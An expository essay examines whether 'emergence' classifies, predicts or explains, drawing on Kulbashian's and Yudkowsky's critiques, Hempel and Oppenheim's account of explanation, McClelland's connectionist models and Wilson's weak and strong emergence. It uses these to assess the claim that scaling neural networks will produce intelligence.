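# Whether emergence is a category or a theory, and whether scale produces intelligence

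## Background: emergence, explanation and neural networks

A property of a whole is emergent if it depends on the parts but no part has it. Water is wet but a water molecule is not, and a piece of gold is shiny but a gold atom is not. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025) gives both examples in a survey of the idea across physics, biology, sociology and computer science. Philosophers have used the word since the nineteenth century, mostly in arguments about life and mind. It has since entered research on artificial intelligence, where some people expect intelligence to emerge from large enough artificial neural networks, as it emerged from the neurons of the brain. How far the example of the brain supports that expectation depends on whether calling something emergent classifies a known fact, predicts a new one or explains either.

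### Everyday cases and a minimal definition

A snowflake starts as a frozen cloud droplet, ten to twenty thousandths of a millimetre across. It takes up water vapour and grows into a tiny six-sided prism, because the molecules in ice line up in a hexagonal array and vapour sticks less readily to the smooth faces that lie along it. The six corners stick out into the humid air, so they collect vapour faster than the rest of the crystal. This makes them stick out farther, and they grow into six branches. *Snow Crystals* (Libbrecht, 2019) also explains that the branches match because they travel through the cloud together and meet each change of temperature and humidity at the same moment, with nothing passing between them. The finished crystal has six elaborate, nearly identical arms, a structure that no water molecule has.

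Traffic jams can form without an accident or roadworks. Small variations in speed produce a dense patch, drivers brake as they reach it, and the braking spreads to the cars behind. According to *Statistical Physics of Traffic Flow*, the front of such a jam moves backwards along the road at about 15 km/h, although no car in it does. To produce a jam, researchers in Japan asked 22 drivers to hold a steady 30 km/h on a 230-metre circular track with no bottleneck, and the cars came to a standstill.

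Desert harvester ants lose water while foraging and get water from the fats in the seeds they bring home. Gordon (2014), in *The Ecology of Collective Behavior*, describes how a colony manages this tradeoff with no ant in charge. Foragers leave the nest in response to meeting other foragers returning with food. When seeds are plentiful, ants find them quickly and return sooner, which prompts more ants to leave. When seeds are scarce, few ants leave and the colony saves water. The colony thus matches its foraging to the food supply, though no single ant measures that supply. Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012), in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information*, built a simple probabilistic model of this behaviour.

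In all these cases the property of the whole depends on the parts, as a traffic jam depends on cars. It is also somewhat independent of them. Cars join the jam at the back and leave it at the front, so after a few minutes it may contain none of the original cars, yet it is still the same jam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* treats this combination of dependence and autonomy as the general notion of emergence, and uses a tornado as its example.

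The minimal definition is loose. A bag of sand may weigh a kilogram although no grain in it does, so the bag's weight counts as emergent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* makes the same point about weight in general, and traces the usual remedy to G. H. Lewes, who coined the term in 1875. Lewes called an effect "resultant" if it is the sum of the parts' contributions, and "emergent" if it differs from them in kind. McKenzie likewise excludes mass, volume and charge. Philosophers also distinguish weak emergence, where the parts and their laws fully determine the whole, from strong emergence, where the whole has powers that do not follow from those of its parts. McKenzie acknowledges that there is no agreed definition beyond this, as do Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) in *Large Language Models and Emergence*.

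Under the minimal definition, a property can be emergent without appearing suddenly or surprising anyone, though people often associate both with the word. McKenzie reviews twelve further characteristics, including unpredictability and discontinuity, and leaves them all out of his definition because some may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a whole to have a new property. By contrast, research on language models uses the word more narrowly, for an ability that smaller models lack and larger models have, usually with the suggestion that it appeared abruptly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this sense related to the older one but distinct from it.

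### Classification, hypothesis and explanation

A person who says that water freezes may be classifying the change as one from liquid to solid, like the setting of candle wax or molten lead. That classification can be correct and useful without predicting which ponds will have ice on them tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* uses the entry in a bird guidebook as a comparison. The entry may be accurate, but it is "merely descriptive" and doesn't explain why the species looks or behaves as it does. Classifications do sometimes help with prediction. Someone who learns that a bird is a duck can expect it to swim, but only because ducks have a lot in common besides the features people use to identify them.

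A hypothesis is about what someone will observe, so it can turn out to be false. For example, the hypothesis that the droplets in a cloud freeze as soon as the cloud is colder than 0 °C is false. Libbrecht reports that no droplet freezes right at 0 °C, most freeze at around −10 °C, and a few are still liquid at −20 °C. Pure water can stay liquid to nearly −40 °C.

Explaining the freezing means saying why it happens. *The Logic of Explanation* by Hempel and Oppenheim, a founding text of the modern debate first published in 1948, describes the aim of explanation as answering "why?" and not only "what?". Woodward (1997) added the test that a good explanation lets its user work out how the outcome would have changed under different conditions.

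The account of the cloud droplets passes that test. Below 0 °C ice is the stable form of water, but a small crystal has to form first, and very small crystals tend to melt again. A foreign surface makes this first step easier, so a droplet's freezing temperature depends largely on the speck of dust inside it. An average speck starts freezing at around −10 °C, while silver iodide can start it at −4 °C and certain bacterial proteins at −2 °C. Someone with this explanation can say what would have happened to the same droplet with a different speck or none, and can make a fair guess about a droplet nobody has examined. They can also say when water would *not* have frozen, which they could not do from the classification.

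People can often forecast a phenomenon reliably before they can fully explain it. Observers have long known that snow crystals grow mainly as thin plates near −15 °C and as slender columns near −5 °C, and they can use this pattern to forecast the shape of tomorrow's snow. Yet in 2019 Libbrecht, after two decades of work on the subject, still described a complete understanding of the pattern as elusive. A reliable forecast does still require some regularity that extends from the cases already seen to the one being forecast.

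The same distinctions apply to the ants. Calling the colony's foraging emergent classifies it as a property of the colony and not of any single ant. Gordon's account of the meetings at the nest also lets us predict that fewer ants would go out if someone held back the returning foragers, however many seeds lay in the desert.

### Artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function that consists of many small, simple ones. The small functions go by the name of units or artificial neurons, after a loose resemblance to nerve cells. A typical unit takes in some numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes on

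*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*),

where *f* is some simple rule, such as "keep the number if it is positive, otherwise give zero". The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next. The weights *w* and the constants *b* are the network's parameters. A large network has billions of them or more, and they fix what it computes.

The parameters start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, is trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the opening of a sentence, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text.

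The loss measures how bad the model's predictions are. For a single token it is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. This loss is zero when *p* is 1, about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and by how much, and the training program shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats these steps over an enormous amount of text. Programmers write the procedure, but as CSET points out, they never enter facts such as "apples grow on trees", although trained models do learn such facts.

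Computation here means the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. It rises with the number of parameters and the amount of text, so a network twice as large, with the same design and training text, needs roughly twice the computation. The scale of a model can mean its parameters, its training data, its computation or all of these together. This ambiguity matters for discussions of emergence because parameters are parts of a network in much the way that molecules are parts of a crystal, but the training text is not part of the finished network. When a model improves because it was trained on more text, the improvement does not come from an increase in the number of parts.

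Researchers test what a trained model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One simple benchmark consists of sums with three-digit numbers. If the scoring rule accepts only the exact answer, a model that answers 631 to 347 + 285 gets no credit, although it is only one short. Benchmark scores therefore measure something different from the loss. Training works directly on the loss, but researchers cannot tell from a fall in the loss alone which tasks the model has become able to do.

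A model that can add three-digit numbers has an emergent property by the minimal definition, because the ability depends on the parameters and no single parameter can add. CSET applies the term more broadly, to every ability that a neural network acquires, since people design only its basic structure and the training procedure. Few would dispute the label for abilities that a model already has, but it is harder to say what the label implies about abilities that no model has yet shown.

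### From brains to artificial networks

Calling a property emergent can classify a property already observed or predict a new one. "Intelligence emerged from neurons" is the classifying use. Some brains are intelligent, and their intelligence depends on their neurons, though no single neuron is intelligent. "Intelligence will emerge from a large enough artificial network" is the predictive use, because nobody has yet observed the property in that system. Kulbashian, in *“Emergence” isn’t an explanation, it’s a prayer* (2023), objects to passing from the first use to the second. The brain does establish that parts without intelligence can make up an intelligent whole, but the prediction is a stronger claim because it concerns what *will* happen, and in a different system.

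The first sentence supports the second only if "intelligence" means the same thing in both, which can't be assumed. A network that adds correctly can do something a pocket calculator can also do, and Krakauer and colleagues decline to call calculators intelligent. Anyone who makes the prediction has to say what would count as it coming true.

Brains and artificial networks must also share the feature of neurons that produced intelligence. Both consist of many connected units, but so does a road network. More telling similarities might include the pattern of the connections and the way they change with experience. Krakauer and colleagues note that brains and language models both draw large amounts of structured information from a complex environment, whereas order in a crystal comes from simple interactions between simple elements. Saying that intelligence "emerged" does not explain it, so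 it does not settle whether this similarity is the relevant one.

Adding members to a group does not always make it better at solving problems. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave ants and people the same puzzle, scaled to their sizes. They had to move a large T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The ants worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80, and the people worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in a group of 26 (Weizmann Institute, *Ants vs. Humans*, 2024). Single people were far better at the puzzle than single ants. Larger groups of ants did better than smaller ones, because their shared motion acted as a short-term memory that no single ant has, which helped them keep to a direction and avoid repeating mistakes. People gained nothing from working in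 groups, and when the researchers restricted their communication, groups did worse than individuals. The results for ants therefore could not have been generalized to people. Predicting how group size will affect performance in a new case requires knowing how the members affect one another.

"Large enough" also needs a value, or at least a range. "Water will freeze if it is cold enough" is a testable claim about cloud droplets because we can specify a temperature, −40 °C, and check whether they freeze. If nobody specifies a size for the network, any network that fails to show intelligence may have been too small, so no observation could count against the prediction.

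## The argument that emergence is a category and not a theory

Yervant Kulbashian leads an applied AI team at a robotics company, according to Mind Matters (2023). In his essay Kulbashian grants that consciousness probably emerges from neurons, and he does not claim that artificial networks will never be intelligent. His complaint is about what people take the word "emergence" to establish. His argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

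1. An emergent property differs in kind from the properties of the parts. Nobody could therefore have predicted it from the parts, and people can call a property emergent only after they have observed it.
2. The adjective "emergent" adds no useful information to a sentence.
3. When people use emergence to predict something, the prediction borrows its credibility from cases where they used the word to classify something they had already seen.
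4. The word discourages people from investigating how the parts produce the whole.

*Conclusion:* emergence is a metaphysical category, like "cause", "effect" or "change", and not a theory.

A metaphysical category is a very general kind that covers almost anything that exists or happens. Kulbashian compares explaining the mind by emergence to having a theory of "thing-happened-ness", which would be correct but have no content.

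He uses the premise about hindsight to show that emergence has no predictive power, and the premise about the adjective to show that it has no explanatory power. The claim about borrowed credibility explains why so many people think otherwise. The conclusion does not depend on the premise that the word discourages people from doing research, which is about the harm the word does. Only the premise about hindsight depends on whether anyone has predicted an emergent property before seeing it, which is a question for the history of science.

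### Concepts, laws and explanations

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, give a general reason why a label cannot explain anything by itself. They begin with a mercury thermometer placed in hot water. The mercury column drops for a moment and then rises quickly. It drops because the glass heats first and expands, leaving more room for the mercury. It rises once the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does.

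This explanation combines particular facts, such as that the thermometer is a glass tube with mercury in it, with general laws about how glass and mercury expand. Together they logically imply that the column will drop and then rise. If *C*₁ to *C*ₖ are the statements of fact, *L*₁ to *L*ᵣ are the laws and *E* describes the event, then an explanation has the form

*C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₖ, *L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ᵣ ⟹ *E*.

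Hempel and Oppenheim require that *E* follows from the statements, that it would not follow without the laws, and that the statements are true and can be tested by observation or experiment. Someone who had the same statements in advance could have predicted the event.

"The brain is intelligent because intelligence is an emergent property of neurons" does not have this form. It includes a fact, that brains contain neurons, but no law about which arrangements of neurons produce intelligence. Without such a law, nothing about intelligence follows from the fact. The sentence also fails Woodward's test, which is whether an explanation shows what would have happened under different conditions, because it does not identify which changes to the neurons would make the brain less intelligent.

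Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that "explanatory power never resides in a concept", only in the laws that use the concept. Their example of a failed explanation is the vital force, or "entelechy", by which some biologists explained the phenomena of life. Nobody can see a vital force or a gravitational field, but physicists have laws that give the strength of a gravitational field and the motion of objects in it. By Newton's law, an object twice as far from the centre of the Earth accelerates towards it a quarter as fast, and astronomers can check this. Biologists who believed in the vital force had no law that gave its strength in a frog's egg or predicted what the egg would do if the force were weaker.

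This principle supports Kulbashian, but it applies to every concept. "Mass" and "electric charge" explain nothing by themselves either, and "it fell because of gravity" explains little to someone who knows no law of gravity. To show that emergence has a problem these concepts don't, Kulbashian would have to show that no law uses it. He claims that the term entails no quantifiable facts, but he does not examine any attempt to state one.

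Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, made a similar case in 2007 in *The Futility of Emergence*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He had often heard people say that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon, as if that explained it. He argued that someone who learns this can make no new predictions about minds, and that intelligence remains as mysterious as before. *Emergence Spirals* (2025), a reply on the same forum, quotes his description of the remaining mystery as a "sacred impenetrability".

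Yudkowsky objects to the noun "emergence" when people offer it as an explanation. He accepts the verb phrases "emerges from", "arises from" and "is caused by" if they are followed by a specific model, which readers can then judge on its merits. For example, he accepts the statement that chemistry arises from interactions between atoms according to quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and charged particles.

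John Hopfield's 1982 model of memory meets this condition. McClelland (2010), in *Emergence in Cognitive Science*, describes it as a step towards explaining the mind by the interactions of simple units. Every unit in the network has the value +1 or −1, and a memory is a pattern of values across the units. To store a pattern, the modeller raises the weight between any two units that have the same value in it and lowers the weight between any two that differ. To retrieve it, the modeller gives the network a damaged version of the pattern. The units then update one at a time, and each takes the sign of the weighted sum of the others' values.

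Suppose a network of four units has stored the pattern +1, −1, +1, −1. The weight is +1 between units that agree in the pattern and −1 between units that disagree. If the network starts from +1, −1, +1, +1, only the last unit is wrong. When its turn comes, it computes

(−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) + (−1)(+1) = −3,

which is negative, so it switches to −1 and completes the pattern. No unit contains the memory, so it is fair to say that retrieval emerges from the interactions of the units. The explanation lies in the rules for setting the weights and updating the units, and anyone can use those rules to work out what a different network would do. The model also has a known limit, since it retrieves reliably only if the modeller has stored few patterns.

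One LessWrong commenter called it a category mistake, which means treating a thing as if it belonged to a different kind, to offer emergence as an explanation. The commenter still thought "emergent" was a useful term for sorting explanations of consciousness, and contrasted it with the vital force, which was an attempt at explanation, but a vacuous one. This reply mostly agrees with Kulbashian's conclusion, but a category can be useful even if it explains nothing.

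### The deletion test

Yudkowsky and Kulbashian both invite readers to delete the word "emergent" from a sentence and see whether anything changes. In Yudkowsky's example, "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing". Kulbashian originally wrote that any sentence would mean the same without the word. After this confused some readers, he wrote instead that the adjective adds no new or useful information. He applies the test to two sentences by McClelland, a psychologist and one of the main advocates of the view that mental abilities are emergent.

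The first sentence is about a model of letter perception that McClelland and David Rumelhart published in 1981. The model stores representations of many familiar words. If it receives a made-up word such as "plave", the representations of "place", "plate", "plane" and "slave" all become partly active, because each matches most of its letters. Their combined activity makes all the letters of "plave" easier to perceive. McClelland writes that this process "gives rise to an emergent tendency" to favour strings that fit English spelling, "without explicitly representing this knowledge in a system of rules".

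Deleting "emergent" from this sentence loses nothing, as Kulbashian says. The closing words about rules already give the same information. If we delete those words as well, the reader can no longer tell whether the model contains a rule that English words may begin with "pl" but not with "lp". Earlier models of letter perception did contain rules, so the theories really do differ on this point. "Emergent" is redundant here but not meaningless, like "unmarried" in "unmarried bachelor".

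The other sentence is about deliberate, goal-directed thought, which McClelland agrees plays a part in great intellectual achievements. He suggests that such thought may itself be one of the "emergent consequences" of a lifetime of practice, supported by culture and education. Without "emergent", the sentence could equally describe explicit rules learned through education, such as the steps of long division that a pupil memorises. The word suggests that deliberate thought is not fundamentally made of such rules. Nothing else in the sentence conveys this, so deleting the word does lose information.

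A reader can find that information only in the rest of the article, where McClelland contrasts two approaches to the mind. The symbolic approach treats thinking as operations on symbols. McClelland favours an approach in which simpler processes are fundamental, and symbols and rules approximately describe what those processes produce. Readers of Kulbashian's essay see the sentence on its own, and could reasonably think the adjective adds nothing.

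Researchers can test the difference between the two approaches. Some proponents of stored rules treat "kept" as an exception to the English past-tense rule and hold that speakers must handle it by a separate mechanism. McClelland argues that one system handles all verbs, and that "kept" benefits both from its similarity to "slept" and "wept" and from being nearly regular. He points to behavioural and linguistic evidence, though he acknowledges that other researchers disagree. The predictions come from the models, and the word "emergent" only identifies which family of models McClelland has in mind.

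The premise that the adjective adds nothing is also hard to reconcile with Kulbashian's premise about hindsight. If emergent properties differ in kind from the properties of the parts, then calling a property emergent tells the reader something about the parts. Kulbashian could reply that readers usually know this already, since nobody needs to be told that a single neuron is not intelligent. That is a good reply for familiar examples, but it makes the adjective's value depend on what the reader knows.

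Both critics also try replacing the word "emergent". Yudkowsky substitutes "magical", and Kulbashian says that people would ridicule him if he claimed that transformers, the network design behind most current language models, create intelligence "through a miracle". Neither substitute explains how intelligence comes about, and neither does "emergent". But the substitutes are not equivalent to it, because weak emergence requires that the parts and their laws fully determine the whole, while calling something a miracle usually means denying that those laws are enough.

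In *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, DragonGod (2017) compares "emergent" to "recursive". A recursive algorithm solves a problem by applying itself to smaller versions of it. Quicksort, for example, splits a list into items smaller and larger than a chosen item, then sorts each part the same way. "Quicksort is a recursive algorithm" gives more information than "quicksort is an algorithm". Nobody could write the program from the word "recursive" alone, but someone searching for quicksort would know to ignore algorithms that are not recursive.

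The strength of this comparison depends on who is searching. Someone who expects to find an intelligent component in the brain, such as a soul or a central controller, can rule that out after learning that intelligence is emergent. A researcher who already assumes that intelligence comes from interactions among unintelligent neurons still has to find out which interactions matter. The premise that the adjective "emergent" is uninformative is therefore false in general, but roughly true of the claims about intelligence that worry Kulbashian.

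### What the label excludes

Yudkowsky also objects that the label is too broad. If every whole that arises from the interactions of its parts is emergent, so is everything larger than a quark, a particle with no known parts. Calling a market crash emergent would then mean little more than that it is not a quark. McClelland's examples are indeed varied, and include bubbles, honeycombs, mountains, galaxies, ant colonies, economies and cities.

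A LessWrong commenter defended the term "emergence" with two standard examples from physics: superconductivity, in which a material carries current without resistance, and ferromagnetism, the kind of magnetism that iron has. Yudkowsky answered that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism are emergent too, and that this was the problem. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that a non-superconducting system consists of smaller systems that are also non-superconducting, so the whole has nothing that the parts lack.

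Another commenter pointed out that the disagreement depended on what "non-superconductivity" means. If it means only the absence of superconductivity, the atoms have it as well as the wire, so it is not emergent. If it means ordinary conduction with some resistance, it is a property of many electrons and atoms together, so it is emergent by the minimal definition. The label "emergent" therefore excludes some things, but it still covers many ordinary properties along with the remarkable ones.

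DragonGod argues that emergence is testable. Anyone who calls consciousness an emergent property of the brain predicts that no neuron is conscious to any degree, so finding a conscious neuron would refute the claim. A hive mind whose members were all conscious would not be an example of emergent consciousness. This is a prediction, but only about the parts of a system that people already know is conscious. It doesn't tell anyone whether a different system, such as an artificial network, will be conscious.

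A commenter on DragonGod's post objected that the definition is too broad. A human brain weighs more than a kilogram and no neuron does, so by this definition that weight is as emergent as the ability to appreciate Mozart. The usual remedy is to require that the property differ in kind or be radically new, but the commenter thought this was about as unclear as the word "emergence" itself.

Another reader tried to solve this with a more formal definition. It treats a property as a function *f* that assigns a value to each thing in a domain *D*. The property is emergent for a group of things if the group is in *D* but its individual members are not. Mass is not emergent by this definition, because both a brain and a neuron have mass. Consciousness is emergent if it makes no sense to ask how conscious a neuron is.

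The trouble is that people can choose the domain, and so can change whether a property counts as emergent without any change in the objects themselves. Someone could reasonably give every neuron a consciousness of zero, which puts neurons in *D* and makes consciousness no longer emergent. Conversely, an electron has no single agreed size, so someone could leave electrons out of the domain of "size" and make size emergent.

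Several LessWrong readers defined emergence more narrowly, to exclude design or central control. Prices in a free market are emergent in this sense because they result from many separate transactions, whereas a planning office sets prices in a planned economy. People once thought the queen controlled a bee colony, but the colony's activity comes from the work of many bees. Calling that activity emergent corrects anyone who still believes the queen is in control.

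Psychologists have had a similar dispute about the "central executive", a component of the mind that supposedly controls the others. McClelland reports that many researchers now think control is spread across several brain areas. Botvinick and Plaut diffusely damaged a simulated network that had no central executive, and its behaviour then showed patterns that other researchers had attributed to the loss of one. In this debate, calling control emergent means denying that a separate controller exists, and evidence can count for or against that claim.

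However, the minimal definition does not require an absence of design. No component of a computer can run an operating system alone, but the whole computer can, and engineers designed it to do so. Artificial neural networks fall in between, because people design the training procedure but not the resulting abilities. People who call such an ability emergent are right that nobody wrote it in by hand, but that fact about its origin does not indicate what further abilities a larger network would acquire.

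In 2009 Yudkowsky complained that everyone who told him "emergence" was a useful word gave it a different meaning. The programmer Eric Raymond, for example, took "emergent" to mean that intelligence could not be explained using only neurons and groups of neurons. This is far stronger than saying that no neuron is intelligent, and a researcher could accept either claim and reject the other. Other readers replied that people also disagree about what "cause" and "intelligence" mean and still find those words useful. That is a fair reason to keep the word, but people who mean something stronger than the minimal definition still have to say what they mean.

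*Emergence Spirals* proposes another meaning, in which emergent systems add complexity, so the heat and noise of traffic are not emergent. A commenter pointed out that introducing a new concept under the old name does not answer Yudkowsky's criticism of the old one.

### Borrowed credibility

Kulbashian regards the inference from brains to artificial networks as an equivocation between describing what has already emerged and predicting what will emerge. The inference would be fallacious even if the prediction came true, because it gives no reason to think that the artificial network has whatever mattered in the brain.

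*Emergence Spirals* defends a form of this reasoning, arguing that recognising a familiar pattern in a new system helps people make predictions by analogy. For example, the brain strengthens neural connections that it uses, which resembles natural selection, so what biologists know about evolution may suggest useful questions about the brain. Whether the analogy can also help answer those questions depends on how deep the similarity goes.

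A commenter on that post quoted an example about corporations from Yudkowsky's other writing. Complex adaptations evolve only because DNA passes from parent to offspring with very few errors, about one in every hundred million letters per generation. Corporations compete, sometimes die and occasionally produce offshoots, but nothing preserves their character so faithfully, so selection has little chance to build up improvements over generations. Most of their complex features come from human planning, but a person who reasoned from competition alone would expect those features to come from selection, as they did in animals.

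Hempel and Oppenheim make the same point about the nineteenth-century logician W. S. Jevons, who thought that identifying shooting stars as pieces of a comet was enough to explain them. They reply that this explains the light only if we also know the laws by which friction produces heat and light. Similarly, the statement "both are networks of interacting units" could support a prediction about intelligence only together with a law about which networks become intelligent.

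Treating intelligence as emergent can even make predictions from size less certain. A commenter on DragonGod's post, who had often built computers from separately bought parts, noted that a better processor does not help if it doesn't fit the motherboard's socket, because a computer works only when its parts connect in the right way. The commenter reasoned that if intelligence is emergent in the same sense, more processing power might or might not increase it, depending on the rest of the system.

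Kulbashian gives less evidence that researchers commit the fallacy. His main example is the Human Brain Project, a large research programme that he says justified its cost by pointing to observed cases of emergence, but he quotes nothing from the project to show this. He does quote McClelland, but McClelland only hopes that artificial systems will one day match human abilities, and calls this "a dream".

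The premise about borrowed credibility is therefore sound as a warning about one kind of argument, but it does not apply to everyone who expects larger networks to be more intelligent. A researcher who bases that expectation on measured improvements as networks grow does not commit this fallacy, even if she calls the abilities she expects "emergent".

### Whether the word discourages inquiry

Kulbashian describes how the word "emergence" might hold back research on artificial intelligence. A researcher with a favoured theory finds something it cannot explain, such as empathy or art. Admitting this would be disheartening, so the researcher finds some overlap between the theory and the missing ability and assumes that the rest will emerge with enough time and complexity. Kulbashian likens this to looking for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there.

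Hempel and Oppenheim had a related worry about a more specific doctrine, held by some earlier writers, that certain phenomena were absolutely unpredictable and that people should accept them with "natural piety". They objected that this encourages resignation, which they considered "stifling for scientific research". Their objection has force against anyone who says that no explanation is possible, but weak emergence does not imply that.

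Whether the word "emergence" discourages research is an empirical question, but Kulbashian and Yudkowsky offer only personal impressions. One commenter on *Emergence Spirals* looked for evidence by searching the web for "the power of emergence" and found an interview in which Steven Johnson, who wrote a popular book on the subject, called emergence "magical". Others replied that he meant it figuratively, and that a search for such a phrase was bound to turn up careless uses. But in the same answer, Johnson went on to explain how simple agents such as ants produce order by following simple rules.

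The idea of emergence led McClelland to further research on child development. In the balance scale task, children see weights placed at various distances from the pivot of a beam and predict which side will go down. Their answers seem to pass through distinct stages as they grow older. McClelland suspected that these stages emerged from gradual learning, and in 1989 he trained a network on the task. The network learned faster at some times than at others, which produced something like stages, but the transitions between them were not completely abrupt. He and Anna Schapiro returned to the question in 2009 and concluded that the data from children showed the same gradual effects, although he acknowledges that this work remains controversial.

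McClelland also warns that seeing mental abilities as emergent "does not mean that we now understand" them. He writes that even a modeller who has specified every rule and starting value of a network often still lacks a full understanding of what it learns, and that it may never be possible to describe all of it concisely. He presents this as an open question for the next thirty years of research, though Kulbashian might hear some resignation in it. McClelland had by then spent about thirty years modelling the abilities he calls emergent. His example shows that the word need not discourage inquiry, but one careful researcher is not much evidence of how most people use it.

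## What counts as emergent

Kulbashian concludes that emergence is a metaphysical category. Membership in a metaphysical category depends on what things are like, regardless of what anyone knows about them, while membership in an epistemic category depends on what people know. "Unsolved crime" is an epistemic category, because a crime leaves it when a detective solves it, although nothing about the crime itself has changed. Philosophers and physicists disagree about which kind of category emergence is and about what belongs in it.

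### Dependence and autonomy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general notion of emergence combines dependence and autonomy. Both terms are vague, and philosophers have made each precise in several ways.

One form of dependence is supervenience, which means that two things cannot differ in their higher-level properties without differing in their lower-level ones. A picture on a screen supervenes on its pixels, since the picture cannot change unless a pixel does. Another form is realisation, in which a property consists in having a certain role and something in the parts plays that role. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and causes wincing, and in people the activity of nerve cells plays that role. A looser form is causal dependence, in which the parts produce the emergent property according to some law of nature, but the property does not consist in anything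 the parts do.

Autonomy can mean non-aggregativity, where a property is not a simple total that stays the same when the parts are rearranged. Bricks weigh the same however they are arranged, but only some arrangements will hold up a roof. Autonomy can also mean multiple realisability, where different underlying structures can have the same property. For example, any of four chemical forms of vitamin B12 can perform its functions in the body. Finally, it can mean distinctive efficacy, where the property has its own effect on what happens.

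A property can have one of these forms of autonomy and lack another. Many different heaps of bricks weigh a tonne, so the weight is multiply realisable, but it is also just the sum of the bricks' weights. In *Author Meets Critics Session on Metaphysical Emergence*, the philosopher Jessica Wilson (2024) argues that multiple realisability is neither necessary nor sufficient for weak emergence. It is not sufficient because a sceptic can say that the function of vitamin B12 is just the property of having the first, second, third or fourth structure.

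### Weak and strong emergence

In strong emergence, unlike weak emergence, the whole has powers that do not follow from those of its parts. Suppose that another world contained an atom-for-atom copy of a human brain but had different laws connecting brains with experience. Someone who thinks consciousness is strongly emergent can say that the copy might have no experiences, but someone who thinks it is weakly emergent has to deny this, because on that view the atoms and the laws that govern them determine whether the copy has experiences.

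Strong emergence is hard to reconcile with physics. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, point out that a brain consists of electrons and other particles, and that physicists have a very accurate theory that predicts how these behave. If the brain had extra powers over its particles, those predictions would be wrong, and so, it seems, would the theory. Carroll and Parola describe a possible alternative, which they call augmented emergence, in which additional variables could have no effect in experiments on a few particles and begin to matter only in certain large systems. They add that nothing in current physics gives any reason to expect this.

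Weak emergence has the opposite problem, since it may leave the whole with no effects of its own. Suppose a thirsty person reaches for a glass. If the activity of her neurons is enough to cause the movement, her thirst seems to be either the same thing as that activity or an unnecessary second cause. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if it were a second cause, every human action would have two sufficient causes, like a window hit at the same moment by two rocks that would each have broken it alone. He concluded that we should identify higher-level properties with lower-level ones.

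Wilson's answer to Kim is also the best-known recent case for emergence being real. In *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (Wilson, 2024), she says that emergent features depend on physical ones but are partly autonomous from them, both in what they are and in what they cause. In her book, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Metaphysical Emergence*, she calls a feature weakly emergent if it depends on a physical feature and has some, but not all, of that feature's powers. It is strongly emergent if it has at least one power that the physical feature lacks.

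Surprisingly, the definition of weak emergence makes a property autonomous by giving it fewer powers than the physical state it depends on. If a thirsty person's neurons had been in a slightly different state, she would still have been thirsty and reached for the glass. The power to make her reach therefore belongs to the thirst. Her exact neural state shares that power and has many others that make no difference to the reaching. Because the shared power is used only once, the reaching is not caused twice.

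Karen Bennett, another philosopher, replied that Wilson does not need sets of powers to answer Kim. She says two causes are like the two rocks only if each would have produced the effect without the other. Nobody can take away the thirst and leave the neurons exactly as they are, so thirst and neurons fail this test. Wilson's counterexample is a pair of children who agree that each will throw a ball at a window only if the other does. If both throw, each throw is sufficient to break the window, but if either child had not thrown, the other would not have thrown either. Bennett also objected that Wilson's account does not by itself show that thirst causes anything.

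That objection limits the definition, which specifies what a weakly emergent feature would be but doesn't show that any particular feature has powers of its own. Wilson largely leaves it to scientists to discover which features and powers exist, although Philosophy in Review's *Metaphysical Emergence* (2021) reports that she also argues in her book that emergence does occur. A sceptic can accept everything scientists find about cells and thirst and still insist that only particles exist, arranged in patterns that people find convenient to name. No experiment on cells would settle this dispute, because it is about what it takes for something to be real.

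### Relative to parts, attributes and a theory

Hempel and Oppenheim treated emergence as a matter of what people can know. They started from the common idea that a property is emergent if nobody could infer it from information about the parts, and argued that this definition is incomplete in three ways.

Defining an emergent property as one that cannot be predicted from the parts does not specify what counts as a part. Anyone can find the volume of a brick wall by adding up the volumes of its bricks, but not by adding up the volumes of its molecules, so whether the volume counts as emergent depends on which parts are chosen.

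It also does not specify which facts about the parts we may use. Hempel and Oppenheim credit this point to Kurt Grelling. People have called the liquidity of water emergent because they could not infer it from the properties of hydrogen and oxygen. But forming a liquid when combined with oxygen in the right way is itself a property of hydrogen. Anyone who knows *all* the properties of hydrogen can therefore infer that water is liquid, and nothing is emergent unless we limit which properties we may use.

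The limit has to exclude properties that already contain the answer, but it can reasonably be set in different places. If we know only that two batteries are 1.5 volts each, we cannot infer the voltage of the pair, because it is 3 volts if they are connected end to end and 1.5 volts if they are connected side by side. The pair's voltage is emergent relative to the batteries' voltages alone, but not relative to those voltages and the wiring together.

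Grelling's point is also a problem for strong emergence. If a brain has a new power, a critic can say that its particles always had the disposition to produce that power when arranged as a brain, so the power isn't new. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the collapse objection. Defenders of strong emergence need a principled way to exclude such dispositions from the powers of the particles, just as Hempel and Oppenheim needed one for hydrogen.

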